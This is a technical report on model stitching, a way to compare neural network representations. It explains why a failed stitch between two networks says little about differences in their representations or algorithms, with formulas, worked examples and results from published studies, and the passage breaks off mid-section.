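# What a failed model stitch does and does not rule out

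## What a model stitch is and when it counts as failed

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small trainable layer. Researchers then measure how well the combination does a task that the second network can already do by itself. If it does well, the second network's later layers can evidently use what the first network's early layers compute. If it does badly, the score alone does not show that the two networks represent their inputs differently, let alone that they solve the task in different ways. Interpreting a bad score also requires knowing how researchers built the stitch and how they scored it.

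### Building a stitched network

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a vector of numbers. Each later layer turns the previous layer's vector into another, and the last vector is the network's answer, such as one score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The vector a layer produces for a given input is the network's *activation* at that layer. What a layer does depends on its weights, numbers that training gradually adjusts to lower a *loss*, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. A network is *frozen* when its weights stay fixed while something else trains.

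A stitch needs two frozen networks, a *source* f and a *receiver* g. For an input x, the source runs as far as its layer i and stops there, with the activation f≤i(x). A new *stitching layer* T then turns that activation into a vector of the size that the receiver's layer j would have produced. The receiver's remaining layers, g>j, take this vector as if it had come from the receiver's own early layers, and carry on to an answer. The whole stitched network is

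$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big),$$

and T is the only part of it that trains.

The stitching layer is needed because two networks can hold the same information in different formats. Suppose that for some image the source's activation is (s, r), where s measures stripes and r roundness, while the receiver's own activation for the same image would be (2r, s + 1). The receiver's later layers would not work properly on the source's unmodified vector, even though the two vectors differ only in the order, scale and offset of their entries. Multiplying by a matrix that swaps the two entries and doubles r, then adding the constant vector (0, 1), converts the source's vector exactly into the receiver's. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that plugging one network straight into another would fail even if the two were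 identical apart from the order of their neurons. They also explain that the receiver has to stay frozen because retraining its later layers would leave so much freedom that the result could perform well whatever the source supplied.

A powerful enough stitching layer T could also learn the task itself, so researchers restrict it to a *stitch family*, a set of simple maps. These are usually *affine maps*, which multiply by a matrix and then add a constant vector, as in the example. Activations in an image network often form a grid, with one vector for each region of the picture. In a transformer they form a sequence, with one vector for each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image). In both cases, the standard choice is to apply the same affine map at every position, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) does.

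A stitch also has a direction, so a result for source f and receiver g doesn't establish what would happen with the roles exchanged. Bansal and colleagues found that the early layers of a wide network could improve a narrow one, but not the other way round.

### Scoring it

The definition that most later work builds on comes from Bansal and colleagues. Take the lowest loss that any map in the stitch family 𝒮 can achieve, and subtract the loss of the intact receiver. The difference is the *stitch penalty*:

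$$\text{penalty} = \inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}\big) - \mathcal{L}(g).$$

Here ℒ is the loss on the task, the circles mean that the functions apply from right to left, and "inf" stands for the lowest value over the family. The penalty is in the units of the loss. If ℒ is the share of wrong answers, a penalty of 3 points means that replacing the receiver's early layers causes three more mistakes per hundred inputs. The penalty can also be negative. When Bansal and colleagues stitched a source trained on 25,000 images into a receiver trained on 10,000, the receiver got better.

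The "inf" is taken over every map in the family, but nobody searches the whole family. Bansal and colleagues train the stitching layer step by step on the training data and then estimate the penalty on test data, so they report the loss of the best map that training found. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, describe the performance of a trained stitch as only a lower bound on what is possible, because training can settle in a local minimum (a setting that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere), and where it settles can depend on where it starts. Papers use "penalty" both for the defined quantity, which depends on whether a good stitch exists, and for the measured one, which depends on whether a particular training run found one.

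Csiszárik and colleagues mostly report a ratio instead of a difference. *Relative accuracy* is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the intact receiver's. If the receiver gets 90% of test images right and the stitched network gets 81%, the relative accuracy is 90% and the penalty is 9 percentage points.

The penalty from stitching can also differ between accuracy and loss. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, while cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on, depends on the probability assigned to the correct answer. If a stitched network keeps its top answers but assigns them much lower probability, the penalty can be small in error and large in cross-entropy.

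### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

*Task-loss matching* trains the stitching layer so that the stitched network does well on the task. With y for the correct answer to x, ℓ for the loss on a single example and 𝔼 for an average over the data, the objective is

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Some researchers replace y with the receiver's own output, so that the stitched network learns to imitate the receiver. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both targets and saw no difference that mattered for their main findings.

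*Direct matching* ignores the task. It fits the stitching layer so that its output comes close to the activation that the receiver itself has at layer j for the same input. In its least-squares form, over K sample inputs, the objective is

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| T(f_{\le i}(x_k)) - g_{\le j}(x_k) \big\|^2 .$$

For affine maps, this second problem has a closed-form solution, meaning that a formula gives the best map without step-by-step training. If the rows of a matrix A are the source activations, each with a 1 added at the end for the constant vector, and the rows of a matrix B are the receiver's activations, the best map is A⁺B. Here A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix. Task-loss matching has no such formula in general, because its loss passes through the receiver's later layers, which are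 not linear. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) accordingly lists the training of the stitching layer as a source of instability in the results.

Direct matching has a formula, but it weighs every deviation from the receiver's activation by size alone, whether or not the deviation changes the answer. When Csiszárik and colleagues ran both methods on the same kinds of network pair, direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but at several the stitched network's performance collapsed. Task-loss matching did markedly better. Because the two methods can disagree about whether a given pair stitches, a report that two networks "do not stitch" is incomplete unless it names the objective.

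### How failure came to look informative

The technique predates most of this vocabulary. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2015), Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether the differences between separately trained networks are "genuine or just apparent". Their receiver was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier that on its own misclassified 43% of the test photographs. They gave it the early layers of three other networks of similar structure, one trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one on pictures of places, and one on a mixture of the two.

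With no learned map in between, the error rose above 99%. With a stitching layer after the first convolutional layer, it fell to 43% for all three sources. Deeper stitches had higher error. After the fifth convolutional layer, it was 50% with the ImageNet source and 65% with the places source, which fits the idea that early layers are generic and later ones are specific to the task.

In 2021, two groups independently used the method to test whether networks can be stitched if they differ only in their random starting weights, a narrower question. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched each pair at successive layers. The classifiers included several residual networks, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching added at most about 3% error. Csiszárik and colleagues tested three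 convolutional architectures and found no pair that they considered unmatchable. Their worst case, a stitch after the first convolutional layer of the small residual network ResNet-20, kept about 80% relative accuracy.

These successes made a failed stitch seem informative. Two training runs from different random weights end up with quite different internal values, so it was a finding that one affine map could usually connect them. If ordinary pairs nearly always stitch, a pair that doesn't seems unusual. Bansal and colleagues draw this inference when they explain why their result is not trivial, writing that networks of one architecture with very different internal representations "would fail to be stitching connected".

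The inference has some support in the setting where it was developed, but much less outside it. Both 2021 studies mostly joined image classifiers of the same architecture at corresponding layers. Bansal and colleagues warn that stitching across architectures "can be tricky" and needs a careful choice of stitch family, and Csiszárik and colleagues restrict their claims to well-established convolutional designs. We can't infer from a high success rate between such similar networks how often a stitch should succeed between, say, two language models of different sizes.

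Later work has also made successful stitches harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity used task-loss matching to compare a network's layers with one another. Each layer should come out as most similar to itself, but this happened for only about 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and about 24% in a small vision transformer, whereas direct matching passed the same test every time. Their explanation for the task-loss result is that the stitching layer can reach good task performance by feeding the receiver activations unlike any it normally produces.

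### Where to draw the line

None of these papers sets a score below which a stitch counts as failed. Bansal and colleagues define success as a "low penalty" without specifying how low. Csiszárik and colleagues use a cut-off of 80% relative accuracy in one experiment, but only to discard poor stitching layers before comparing the rest. Lenc and Vedaldi's worst result is 65% error, with the places source, but they still describe the features as compatible "to an extent".

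These standards differ widely when put on the same scale. The ResNet-20 receivers averaged about 92% accuracy, so a relative accuracy of 80% means roughly 74% correct, a loss of about 18 points. Lenc and Vedaldi's worst stitch lost 22 points, for a relative accuracy of about 61%. Both losses counted as compatible in their own studies, while the largest loss in another study was about 3 points. Under a 5-point limit, both would be failures.

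At least three different results go by the name of a failed stitch, and they support different conclusions.

If accuracy drops by only a few points, the receiver's later layers still give the right answer for nearly everything they used to get right. The drop may not reflect any difference between the networks. In the longer journal version of their paper, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) ran a *self-stitch*, in which source and receiver are the same network. The perfect stitch in this case is the map that changes nothing. Training from random values did not quite find that map, and the network lost a modest amount of accuracy. Requiring no drop in accuracy is therefore too strict a standard for a trained stitch.

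A collapse to chance is a far more severe failure, in which the stitched network does no better than a guess that ignores the input. The accuracy of such a guess depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, guessing gets 10% right, or about 11% in relative accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with forty yes-or-no attributes, most of them unevenly split between yes and no. Always giving the more common answer there yields 80.5% accuracy, which is 87.63% relative to the receiver. A relative accuracy of 85% would therefore be below chance on CelebA, although it would be a middling result on CIFAR-10.

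A stitch can also count as failed if it scores below a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the answer directly from the source's activations through a single affine map, without the receiver. If a probe gets 70% right and the stitched network only 50%, the source's activations contain what the task needs in an easily readable form, and the problem is in passing it to the receiver's layers. If the probe also gets only 50%, the source may not have made the information accessible yet. As Bansal and colleagues note, probes do poorly on early layers, so beating one there is easy and proves little.

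In this report, a stitch counts as *failed* when the stitched network performs clearly worse than the intact receiver, by more than the variation between repeated runs. The report gives the size of the loss wherever a source does, and uses "collapse" only for performance at or near chance. Whether a loss is large enough to need explaining is a separate judgement, best made by comparing it with the loss from a self-stitch at the same layer, with the same stitch family and training. "Failed" describes only this measured result, not how either network computes.

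## The steps from a failed stitch to a difference in algorithm

A failed stitch is a fact about one trained stitching layer. The conclusion people usually want from it is about two networks, and several claims lie in between:

1. Training found no stitching layer that works well.
2. No map in the stitch family works well.
3. No simple map of any kind makes the source's activations usable by the receiver.
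4. The two networks represent their inputs differently.
5. The two networks use different algorithms.

Researchers observe only the first claim on the list. To get from each claim to the next, they need an assumption that the failed stitch does not test.

### What each step assumes

A failed stitch shows that the stitch family contains no good map only if training would have found one that existed. It shows that no simple map works only if the family also includes every map that just changes the format, and the usual family does not. That family applies an affine map separately at each position, so it cannot shift a grid of activations one place to the left, even though two networks whose grids differ only by such a shift hold the same information.

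Inferring from a failed stitch that the representations differ assumes that the receiver can tolerate small errors in its input. A simple map may turn the source's activations into the receiver's with only a small error, but if the receiver's later layers magnify that error, the stitched network still fails. The claim that the algorithms differ also assumes that two networks with the same algorithm would have matching activations at the layers where the researchers happened to cut. That assumption is doubtful enough to need a separate argument.

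These assumptions are easy to miss because people often reason in the other direction, from difference to failure. Bansal and colleagues, for example, say that networks with very different internals would fail to stitch. Inferring a difference from a failure requires the converse, that networks with similar internals would succeed. Flu usually causes a fever, but a fever is good evidence of flu only if other causes are unlikely, and the same is true of a failed stitch as evidence of different internals.

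The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A hypothesis rarely predicts anything by itself. It does so together with auxiliary assumptions, for example about the instruments, and a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole group is false. Let H be the hypothesis that a simple map links the two representations. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the assumptions that the stitch family contains this map, that training finds it, and that the receiver tolerates whatever error remains. Together they predict a good stitch. If the stitch fails, all that follows is

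$$\neg H \;\lor\; \neg A_1 \;\lor\; \neg A_2 \;\lor\; \neg A_3,$$

that is, at least one of the four is false. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, make the point about A₂ when they note that an unsuccessful stitch could simply mean that nobody found a good enough mapping. They go on to argue that we can't draw any meaningful conclusion from whether two networks stitch. For failures this seems too strong. Researchers can test the auxiliary assumptions, and the better these hold up, the more of the blame falls on H.

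### Three parts of the penalty

The same problem shows up in the arithmetic of the stitch penalty. Write ℒ(T) for the loss of the stitched network with stitching layer T, and T̂ for the layer that training actually produced. Adding and subtracting two intermediate losses gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat T)-\mathcal{L}(g)=\underbrace{\Big[\mathcal{L}(\hat T)-\inf_{T\in\mathcal S}\mathcal{L}(T)\Big]}_{\text{search gap}}+\underbrace{\Big[\inf_{T\in\mathcal S}\mathcal{L}(T)-\inf_{\text{all }T}\mathcal{L}(T)\Big]}_{\text{family gap}}+\underbrace{\Big[\inf_{\text{all }T}\mathcal{L}(T)-\mathcal{L}(g)\Big]}_{\text{information gap}}.$$

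The *search gap* is how far training fell short of the best map in the family. The *family gap* is the part of the penalty that comes from allowing only simple maps. The *information gap* is the part that remains when "all T" are allowed, meaning every function from the source's activations to the receiver's, however complicated, including functions that mix positions. The information gap can be negative, but the other two can't, apart from noise in a finite test set. The penalty that Bansal and colleagues define is the sum of the family gap and the information gap. The penalty that researchers measure also includes the search gap.

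Suppose a receiver has an error rate of 10% and the stitched network has an error rate of 40%. The experiment measures only the total penalty of 30 points, which could come entirely from any one of three gaps. If it is all search gap, a better training recipe would remove it. If it is all family gap, the source contains the information the receiver needs, but in a format that no simple map can convert. If it is all information gap, the source has discarded information that the task requires.

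### Why unlimited maps say little about format

The information gap is near zero, or below it, whenever the source's activation still determines the right answer. For every possible answer c, some activation z_c makes the receiver output c, so T can compute the right answer from the source's activation and output the matching z_c. This stitching layer does the entire task and uses the receiver only to output the result, but the definition of "all T" allows it.

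When two networks both do the task, we can bound the information gap without running an experiment. The source's later layers compute an answer from its activation, so T can copy those layers and output the z_c for that answer. The stitched network then makes exactly the source's errors, so the information gap, measured in error, is at most the source's error minus the receiver's. If the intact source gets 91% right and the intact receiver 92%, lost information can account for at most one point of any penalty between them, at any layer. The rest must come from the search or the family.

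If stitching fails even when T can be any map, the source activations lack information the receiver needs. When two inputs with different correct answers produce the same source activation, every T gives them the same output, so the stitched network gets at least one of them wrong. For example, if the source's early layers discard colour, the stitched network can't distinguish red lamps from green ones that are otherwise alike. If 20% of the inputs come in such pairs, no stitching layer can bring the error below 10%.

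The stitching procedure can also lose information that the source still has. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitching backwards, from a later layer into an earlier one, gave high accuracy, but stitching forwards did not. Layers of an image network often have different grid sizes, so a stitch between them has to resize the grid. Hernandez and colleagues point out that their method of enlarging a grid loses no information, but their method of shrinking it does. On their account, the failed forward stitches are at least partly due to the family gap, since a map that shrank the grid differently might have kept what the receiver needed.

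A successful stitch, by contrast, shows little when the source determines the answer, even if the stitching map is simple. Smith and colleagues trained receivers to recognise greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. They then took sources trained on plain patches of colour and trained a stitching layer to map each colour to one of the ten digit classes. The stitched networks reached 100% accuracy at every layer tested, so the penalty was slightly negative. In another test, they used no source network. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, made 6,000 noisy samples around each, and stitched these into a digit classifier with full success. They also report similar successes between networks trained on different tasks and even different kinds of data. The stitching layer in the digit experiments was a single convolution with normalization on either side, so a nearly affine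 map is enough when the source's activations already fall into ten separate clusters.

The family gap is therefore the part of the penalty that bears most directly on whether two networks hold the same information in different formats. It is also the part that depends on the choice of family. Almost any two networks look different under a narrow family, but the gap shrinks as the family grows, and a wide enough family makes any two networks that do the task look the same.

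### Two readings of a failure

The literature contains two views of how much a failed stitch can prove. One follows from Csiszárik and colleagues' point that a trained stitch's performance is only a lower bound on what the best map in the family can achieve. The measured penalty is therefore an upper bound on the best map's penalty. A small measured penalty shows that the best map's penalty is also small, but a large one is compatible with any value below it. Csiszárik and colleagues looked at how often this matters by training stitching layers between the same two networks from 50 random starting points and from 50 least-squares solutions (direct matching). Most runs ended with accuracy of the same order. Some runs from random starting points got stuck at poor solutions, while those from least-squares solutions did consistently well.

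Balogh and Jelasity are more willing to draw a conclusion from failure. They regard task-loss matching as too permissive to prove similarity, but say it can still provide evidence for a lack of functional similarity. They don't spell out the argument, but presumably it is that the test accepts odd solutions as well as faithful ones, so if it finds no solution at all, there can't be a faithful one. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, similarly describe task-loss objectives as potentially too "forgiving", and direct matching as potentially too "penalizing", since it also penalizes harmless mismatches. On this view, a failure under direct matching is weaker evidence of a functional difference than a failure under task-loss matching.

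This argument is sound as a claim about which maps exist. Any map that reproduces the receiver's activations closely enough to preserve its answers also has a low task loss, so if no map in the family has a low task loss, none reproduces the activations that closely. But an experiment shows only what training found, and a permissive criterion helps only if training finds the additional maps it allows.

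Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, provide a case where it did not. They stitched DINOv2, a large image network trained on pictures alone, into SigLIP2, which trained on pictures paired with text. The stitch came after layer 2 of 24, the stitching layer was a small two-layer network, and the task was fMoW, a classification problem on satellite images. SigLIP2 by itself, with a linear classifier on its final features, got 53.5% right. The stitched network's accuracy depended heavily on how they trained the same kind of stitching layer:

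| Training of the stitching layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task loss, from a random start | 25.1% |
| Direct matching only | 49.4% |
| Direct matching, then task loss | 33.1% |
| Final-feature matching, then task loss | 51.7% |

Final-feature matching trains the stitching layer so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's last-layer features. The most successful recipe starts with this matching and then switches to the task loss.

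Mai and colleagues would have reported a penalty of 28.4 points, under the most forgiving objective available, if they had stopped after the first row. The last row shows that at least 26.6 of those points were search gap, because a stitching layer of the same form did that much better. The family gap and the information gap together account for at most 1.8 points. The second row also counts against the permissiveness argument, because direct matching, the stricter method, found a usable stitch that task-loss training had missed.

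Balogh and Jelasity could reply that they never start from random values. They start task-loss training from the direct-matching solution, which should protect it from the worst failures, and the consistent least-squares runs of Csiszárik and colleagues support them. The protection isn't complete, though. In the third row, task-loss training also began from direct matching and still finished 18.6 points below the best recipe. (Mai and colleagues used a more flexible stitching layer and much larger networks, so this does not show that the same thing happened in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments.)

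The starting point mattered much less at deep stitches. After layer 22, the random start reached 68.6%, and starting from final-feature matching raised this to only 71.8%. So Balogh and Jelasity's reading is reasonable wherever there is independent reason to think the search gap is small. Their reading would have been wrong at layer 2 of this pair, where there was no such reason.

### A bound on the best stitch

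There is a theorem for the step from "no simple map works" to "the representations differ". Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, relate the loss of the best stitch to *kernel alignment*, a standard way of comparing representations. Each network has a table of the inner products between its activations for every pair of inputs. Each inner product serves as a measure of how similar the network makes those two inputs. Kernel alignment measures how closely the two networks' tables agree, and it equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

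The theorem uses a one-sided relative of this score,

$$\tilde A=\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|S f_{\le i}(x)-g_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where S ranges over matrices. This is the part of the receiver's activations that no linear map can predict from the source's. Insulla and colleagues assume that the loss is the squared error between output and correct answer, that the stitching layer is linear, and that the receiver's remaining layers are *Lipschitz* with constant κ. The last condition means that moving their input by a distance d moves their output by at most κd. Taking the square root of both sides of their inequality gives

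$$\sqrt{\inf_{S}\mathcal{L}(S)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(g)}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}.$$

The distance from the stitched network's output to the correct answer is at most its distance to the receiver's output plus the receiver's own distance to the correct answer. The Lipschitz condition limits the distance between the two outputs to κ times the mismatch at the stitch, and choosing the best matrix makes that mismatch as small as possible.

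Read forwards, the result is that well-aligned networks stitch well. A failed stitch calls for the contrapositive, which is

$$\sqrt{\tilde A}\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt{\inf_S\mathcal{L}(S)}-\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(g)}}{\kappa}.$$

If the best linear stitch is bad, part of the receiver's activation can't be predicted linearly from the source. The minimum size of that part depends on κ. Suppose the receiver's squared error is 0.04 and the best stitch's is 0.25, so the square roots are 0.2 and 0.5, and the receiver's activations have a mean squared length of 1. With κ = 1, the unpredictable part is at least 0.09, or 9% of the total, which is a real difference. With κ = 30, it is at least 0.0001, or 0.01%, and networks that differed by only that much would count as having the same representation for almost any purpose.

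A large κ is a realistic worry when many layers follow the stitch, because the constants of successive layers can multiply. Mai and colleagues saw something like this amplification when they trained stitching layers by direct matching. The mismatch was on the order of 10⁻³ at the stitch but much larger in the final features, especially when the stitch was at a shallow layer.

The contrapositive also applies only to the best stitch. Using a trained stitch's loss in the formula instead of the best stitch's would make a search gap look like a difference between representations. It is simpler to estimate Ã from a sample of activations than to infer it from a failed stitch, because the direct-matching formula gives the best matrix.

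Insulla and colleagues also note that, although the theorem implies that aligned networks stitch well, good stitching doesn't imply alignment. This fits the successes that Smith and colleagues obtained with colour patches and noise.

Another of their results covers stitches just before the receiver's last layer. If that layer is linear, it and a linear stitching layer combine into a single linear map, so the stitched network is a linear classifier on the source's features. Under their assumptions, its lowest loss equals the lowest loss the source's own kind of network can reach. A penalty there shows only that the source does worse at the task than the receiver, so a weak source would produce one even if the two networks had learned the same kinds of feature.

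### How far one failure should move a belief

None of this makes a failed stitch worthless as evidence. Its weight depends on how often stitches fail when the representations do not differ, which we can call the *false-failure rate*. Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that the two representations differ. Let h be the probability of a failure if they do, and q the false-failure rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they differ, given a failure, is

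$$P(\text{differ}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 pairs of networks differ in algorithm, so p = 0.5. If h is 0.95, 95 of the differing pairs fail to stitch. If the false-failure rate is 0.40, 40 of the other pairs also fail. Then 95 of the 135 failures come from pairs that differ, so the probability that a failed pair differs is about 0.70. If the false-failure rate is 0.05, only 5 of the other pairs fail, and the probability rises to 0.95.

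Modest doubts about the auxiliary assumptions are enough to produce a false-failure rate of about 0.40. Suppose that the assumptions about the family, the training and the receiver's tolerance each hold independently with probability 0.85, and that a stitch fails if any of them is false. All three then hold only 61% of the time, so the false-failure rate is 0.39. To get the rate down to 0.05, each assumption would have to hold more than 98% of the time.

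The value of h is also generous. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched networks that used entirely different information, so a real difference often produces no failure. If h were only 0.5, a failure would raise the probability of a difference from 0.50 to 0.56 with a false-failure rate of 0.40, but to 0.91 with a rate of 0.05. Permissive stitching misses many real differences, but this weakens the evidence from a failure relatively little as long as false failures are rare.

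The result also depends on the prior. For two image classifiers of the same design that differ only in their random starting weights, a prior of 0.1 might be fairer than 0.5, because past stitches between such networks have nearly always worked. With h back at 0.95, the probability of a difference after a failed stitch is then only 21% at the higher false-failure rate and 68% at the lower one. After a single failure between such networks, the researcher should check the training code first.

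A second failure in a repeat of the experiment would raise the first posterior from 0.70 to about 0.85 if both false and real failures were independent between runs. The actual increase is likely to be smaller, because a stitch family that lacks the right map lacks it in every run, and a poor training recipe tends to fail in the same way each time. A second failure adds the most evidence when the researchers have changed something that could have caused the first, such as the starting point, the training objective or the stitch family.

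## When training misses a stitch that exists

A search gap is easiest to recognise when we know that a good map exists. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched the image transformer ViT-Base to itself and trained the stitching layer to imitate the receiver's outputs, but training failed to recover the identity map. With two different networks, nobody knows the right map in advance, so the same kind of failure can easily be mistaken for a difference between the networks.

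### Training through a frozen receiver

Each training step computes the *gradient*, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill. For a stitching layer, this calculation starts at the stitched network's output h and works backwards through every receiver layer after the stitch. Let z be the stitching layer's output and m the number of layers in the receiver. Let J_l be the matrix of slopes of layer l, which describes how each of that layer's outputs responds to a small change in each of its inputs. The gradient that arrives at the stitching layer is

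$$\nabla_z \ell = J_{j+1}^{\top}\, J_{j+2}^{\top} \cdots J_m^{\top}\, \nabla_h \ell .$$

A long product of matrices can shrink some directions almost to nothing and stretch others. Training then gets hardly any signal about errors in the shrunken directions, while the stretched ones force it to take small steps. In stitching, the later layers are frozen and can't adapt to the earlier layers' output as they would in ordinary training, so the stitching layer has to do all the adapting.

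The stitching layer's initial weights matter because the gradients depend on the activations the layer produces. With random weights, those activations are unlike any the receiver normally gets, and the gradients there may be a poor guide to a good map. The labels help little because each image has only one, and many different errors at the stitch lead to the same wrong answer.

Mai and colleagues offer roughly this hypothesis to explain the failures they saw at shallow stitches. It implies that deeper stitches should be easier to train, which we can prove in one case. If only a linear layer follows an affine stitch, the cross-entropy is a *convex* function of the stitching weights, so it has no local minimum above the lowest one. Nonlinear layers after the stitch remove that guarantee.

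### Direct matching avoids the search but changes the question

The squared distance in direct matching is also a convex function of an affine map's weights, and the pseudoinverse formula directly gives weights that minimize it. Balogh and Jelasity computed the map from only 100 images. On the images used for the fit, there is no search gap in distance. But the map with the smallest distance may not give the best answers.

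Suppose the source's activation is a single number a, the receiver's is a single number b, and the receiver answers "yes" whenever b is positive. Three kinds of input are equally common:

| a | b | Least-squares map, 5.5a + 0.5 | Another map, 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 3 |

The least-squares map has a total squared error of 13.5, against 113 for the other map. But it turns the first "no" into a "yes", while the other map gets every answer right. A researcher who tried only direct matching would report that a third of the answers were wrong, even though a perfect affine stitch exists.

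Csiszárik and colleagues observed the same conflict in real networks. They started task-loss training from the least-squares map and tracked how well the stitched activations fitted the receiver's. The fit had to get worse, since it started at its best possible value, but the cross-entropy improved. They also tried to improve direct matching by giving some errors more weight. Weighting by the size of the receiver's activations improved the stitches considerably in a small convolutional network. Weighting by how strongly each activation affected the output did not consistently help.

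Direct matching can also miss a good map if researchers train the map instead of using the formula. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained linear maps to predict one AlexNet-style classifier's activations from another's, without running the receiver's later layers. They added a penalty of varying strength to get maps with few nonzero weights. The maps for the third to fifth convolutional layers did poorly even without the penalty. Li and colleagues left open whether each network's representation was unique or the optimization had produced a poor map.

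Their figures suggest that optimization was at least part of the problem. At the third layer, the prediction error was 0.434 without the penalty and 0.383 with a light one. The map found with the penalty was also available without it, so the unpenalized search had stopped short of the minimum. Overfitting could also produce this pattern, but it seems unlikely because each image supplied 169 activation vectors and the map had fewer than 150,000 weights. Csiszárik and colleagues later described the problem as poor local minima, but a linear map with a squared-error loss has none, so slow progress over the 4,500 training steps is a more likely cause.

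### Random starts and informed starts

Training a stitch on the task loss could get stuck in a local minimum. Csiszárik and colleagues compared 50 random starts with 50 least-squares starts at every layer for three pairs of Tiny-10 networks, small convolutional classifiers that get about 87% right on CIFAR-10. Some of the random starts did poorly, possibly because of local minima.

Stopping too early probably doesn't explain the poor runs. Csiszárik and colleagues trained each stitching layer for 30 passes through the data, and in preliminary tests training had always levelled off before then. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training found a good map.

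With networks this small, a few repeats would usually have exposed the problem. In March 2026, Mai and colleagues found a much larger effect in much larger networks.

### DINOv2 and SigLIP2 in both directions

The rescue at layer 2 described earlier, from 25.1% to 51.7%, comes from a wider comparison in which Mai and colleagues stitched two 24-layer networks, DINOv2-L and SigLIP2-L, in both directions and at six depths. The stitching layer was two affine maps with a simple nonlinear function between them. Their version of fMoW had 62 classes of land use, 14,260 training images and 1,612 test images. They tuned the learning rate over three values, so one badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the failures.

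A linear probe on the intact networks' final features got 46.7% right for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. The stitched networks had these accuracies after task-loss training, either from a random start or after final-feature matching:

| Stitch after layer | DINOv2 → SigLIP2, random start | DINOv2 → SigLIP2, features first | SigLIP2 → DINOv2, random start | SigLIP2 → DINOv2, features first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
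| 2 | 25.1% | 51.7% | 38.7% | 53.8% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 59.8% | 50.7% | 53.8% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 58.3% | 61.9% |
| 14 | 62.3% | 68.0% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| 18 | 68.6% | 72.0% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| 22 | 68.6% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

(Mai and colleagues give the 59.8% at layer 6 as 55.8% in some of their tables.)

Four of the twelve stitches scored below the receiver's own probe when trained from a random start, but only one did after final-feature matching. The gain from matching shrank with depth, from 26.6 points at layer 2 to 3.2 at layer 22 in one direction and, less steadily, from 15.1 to 2.1 in the other.

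Starting from direct matching was less reliable. For SigLIP2 into DINOv2 at layer 2, it ended at 35.8%, slightly worse than a random start. One reason is that the receiver amplifies the tiny errors that direct matching leaves at the stitch. If each layer increased an error by a fifth, an error at layer 2 would be about 55 times as large after the remaining 22 layers, while an error at layer 22 would grow by only 44%. For SigLIP2 into DINOv2, final-feature matching left similarly small errors at the stitch but much smaller ones in the final features. The two methods therefore differed mainly in the direction of the remaining error, and direct matching does not account for which directions the receiver amplifies.

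The success of final-feature matching also complicates the explanation that Mai and colleagues give for the failures. Its gradients pass back through the same frozen layers as those of the task loss, so a long path can't be the whole problem. The task loss's weak supervision probably matters a great deal. It uses one of 62 labels for each image, while final-feature matching, as they define it, uses the receiver's whole final activation, which for these networks is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

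The improved accuracy at layer 2 shows that the 25.1% result was not evidence that the networks are incompatible, but it does not prove that they are fully compatible. Mai and colleagues say their two-stage method consistently beats the linear probes of both networks, but at layer 2 the stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 is still 1.8 points below SigLIP2's probe. That shortfall is hard to interpret because, with 1,612 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.2 points from sampling alone. The stitched network also has an extra trained layer that the probe lacks, which is why Mai and colleagues also ran a self-stitch baseline.

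### Matching every layer after the stitch

*Functional latent alignment*, which Athanasiadis and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares the stitched network with the intact receiver at the stitch and at the layers after it. Write h_l(x) for the activation at the receiver's layer l inside the stitched network, so that h_j(x) is the stitching layer's own output. The objective is

$$\min_{T\in\mathcal S}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{l=j}^{m-1} C_l\,\frac{\big\|h_l(x)-g_{\le l}(x)\big\|}{\big\|g_{\le l}(x)\big\|}\right],$$

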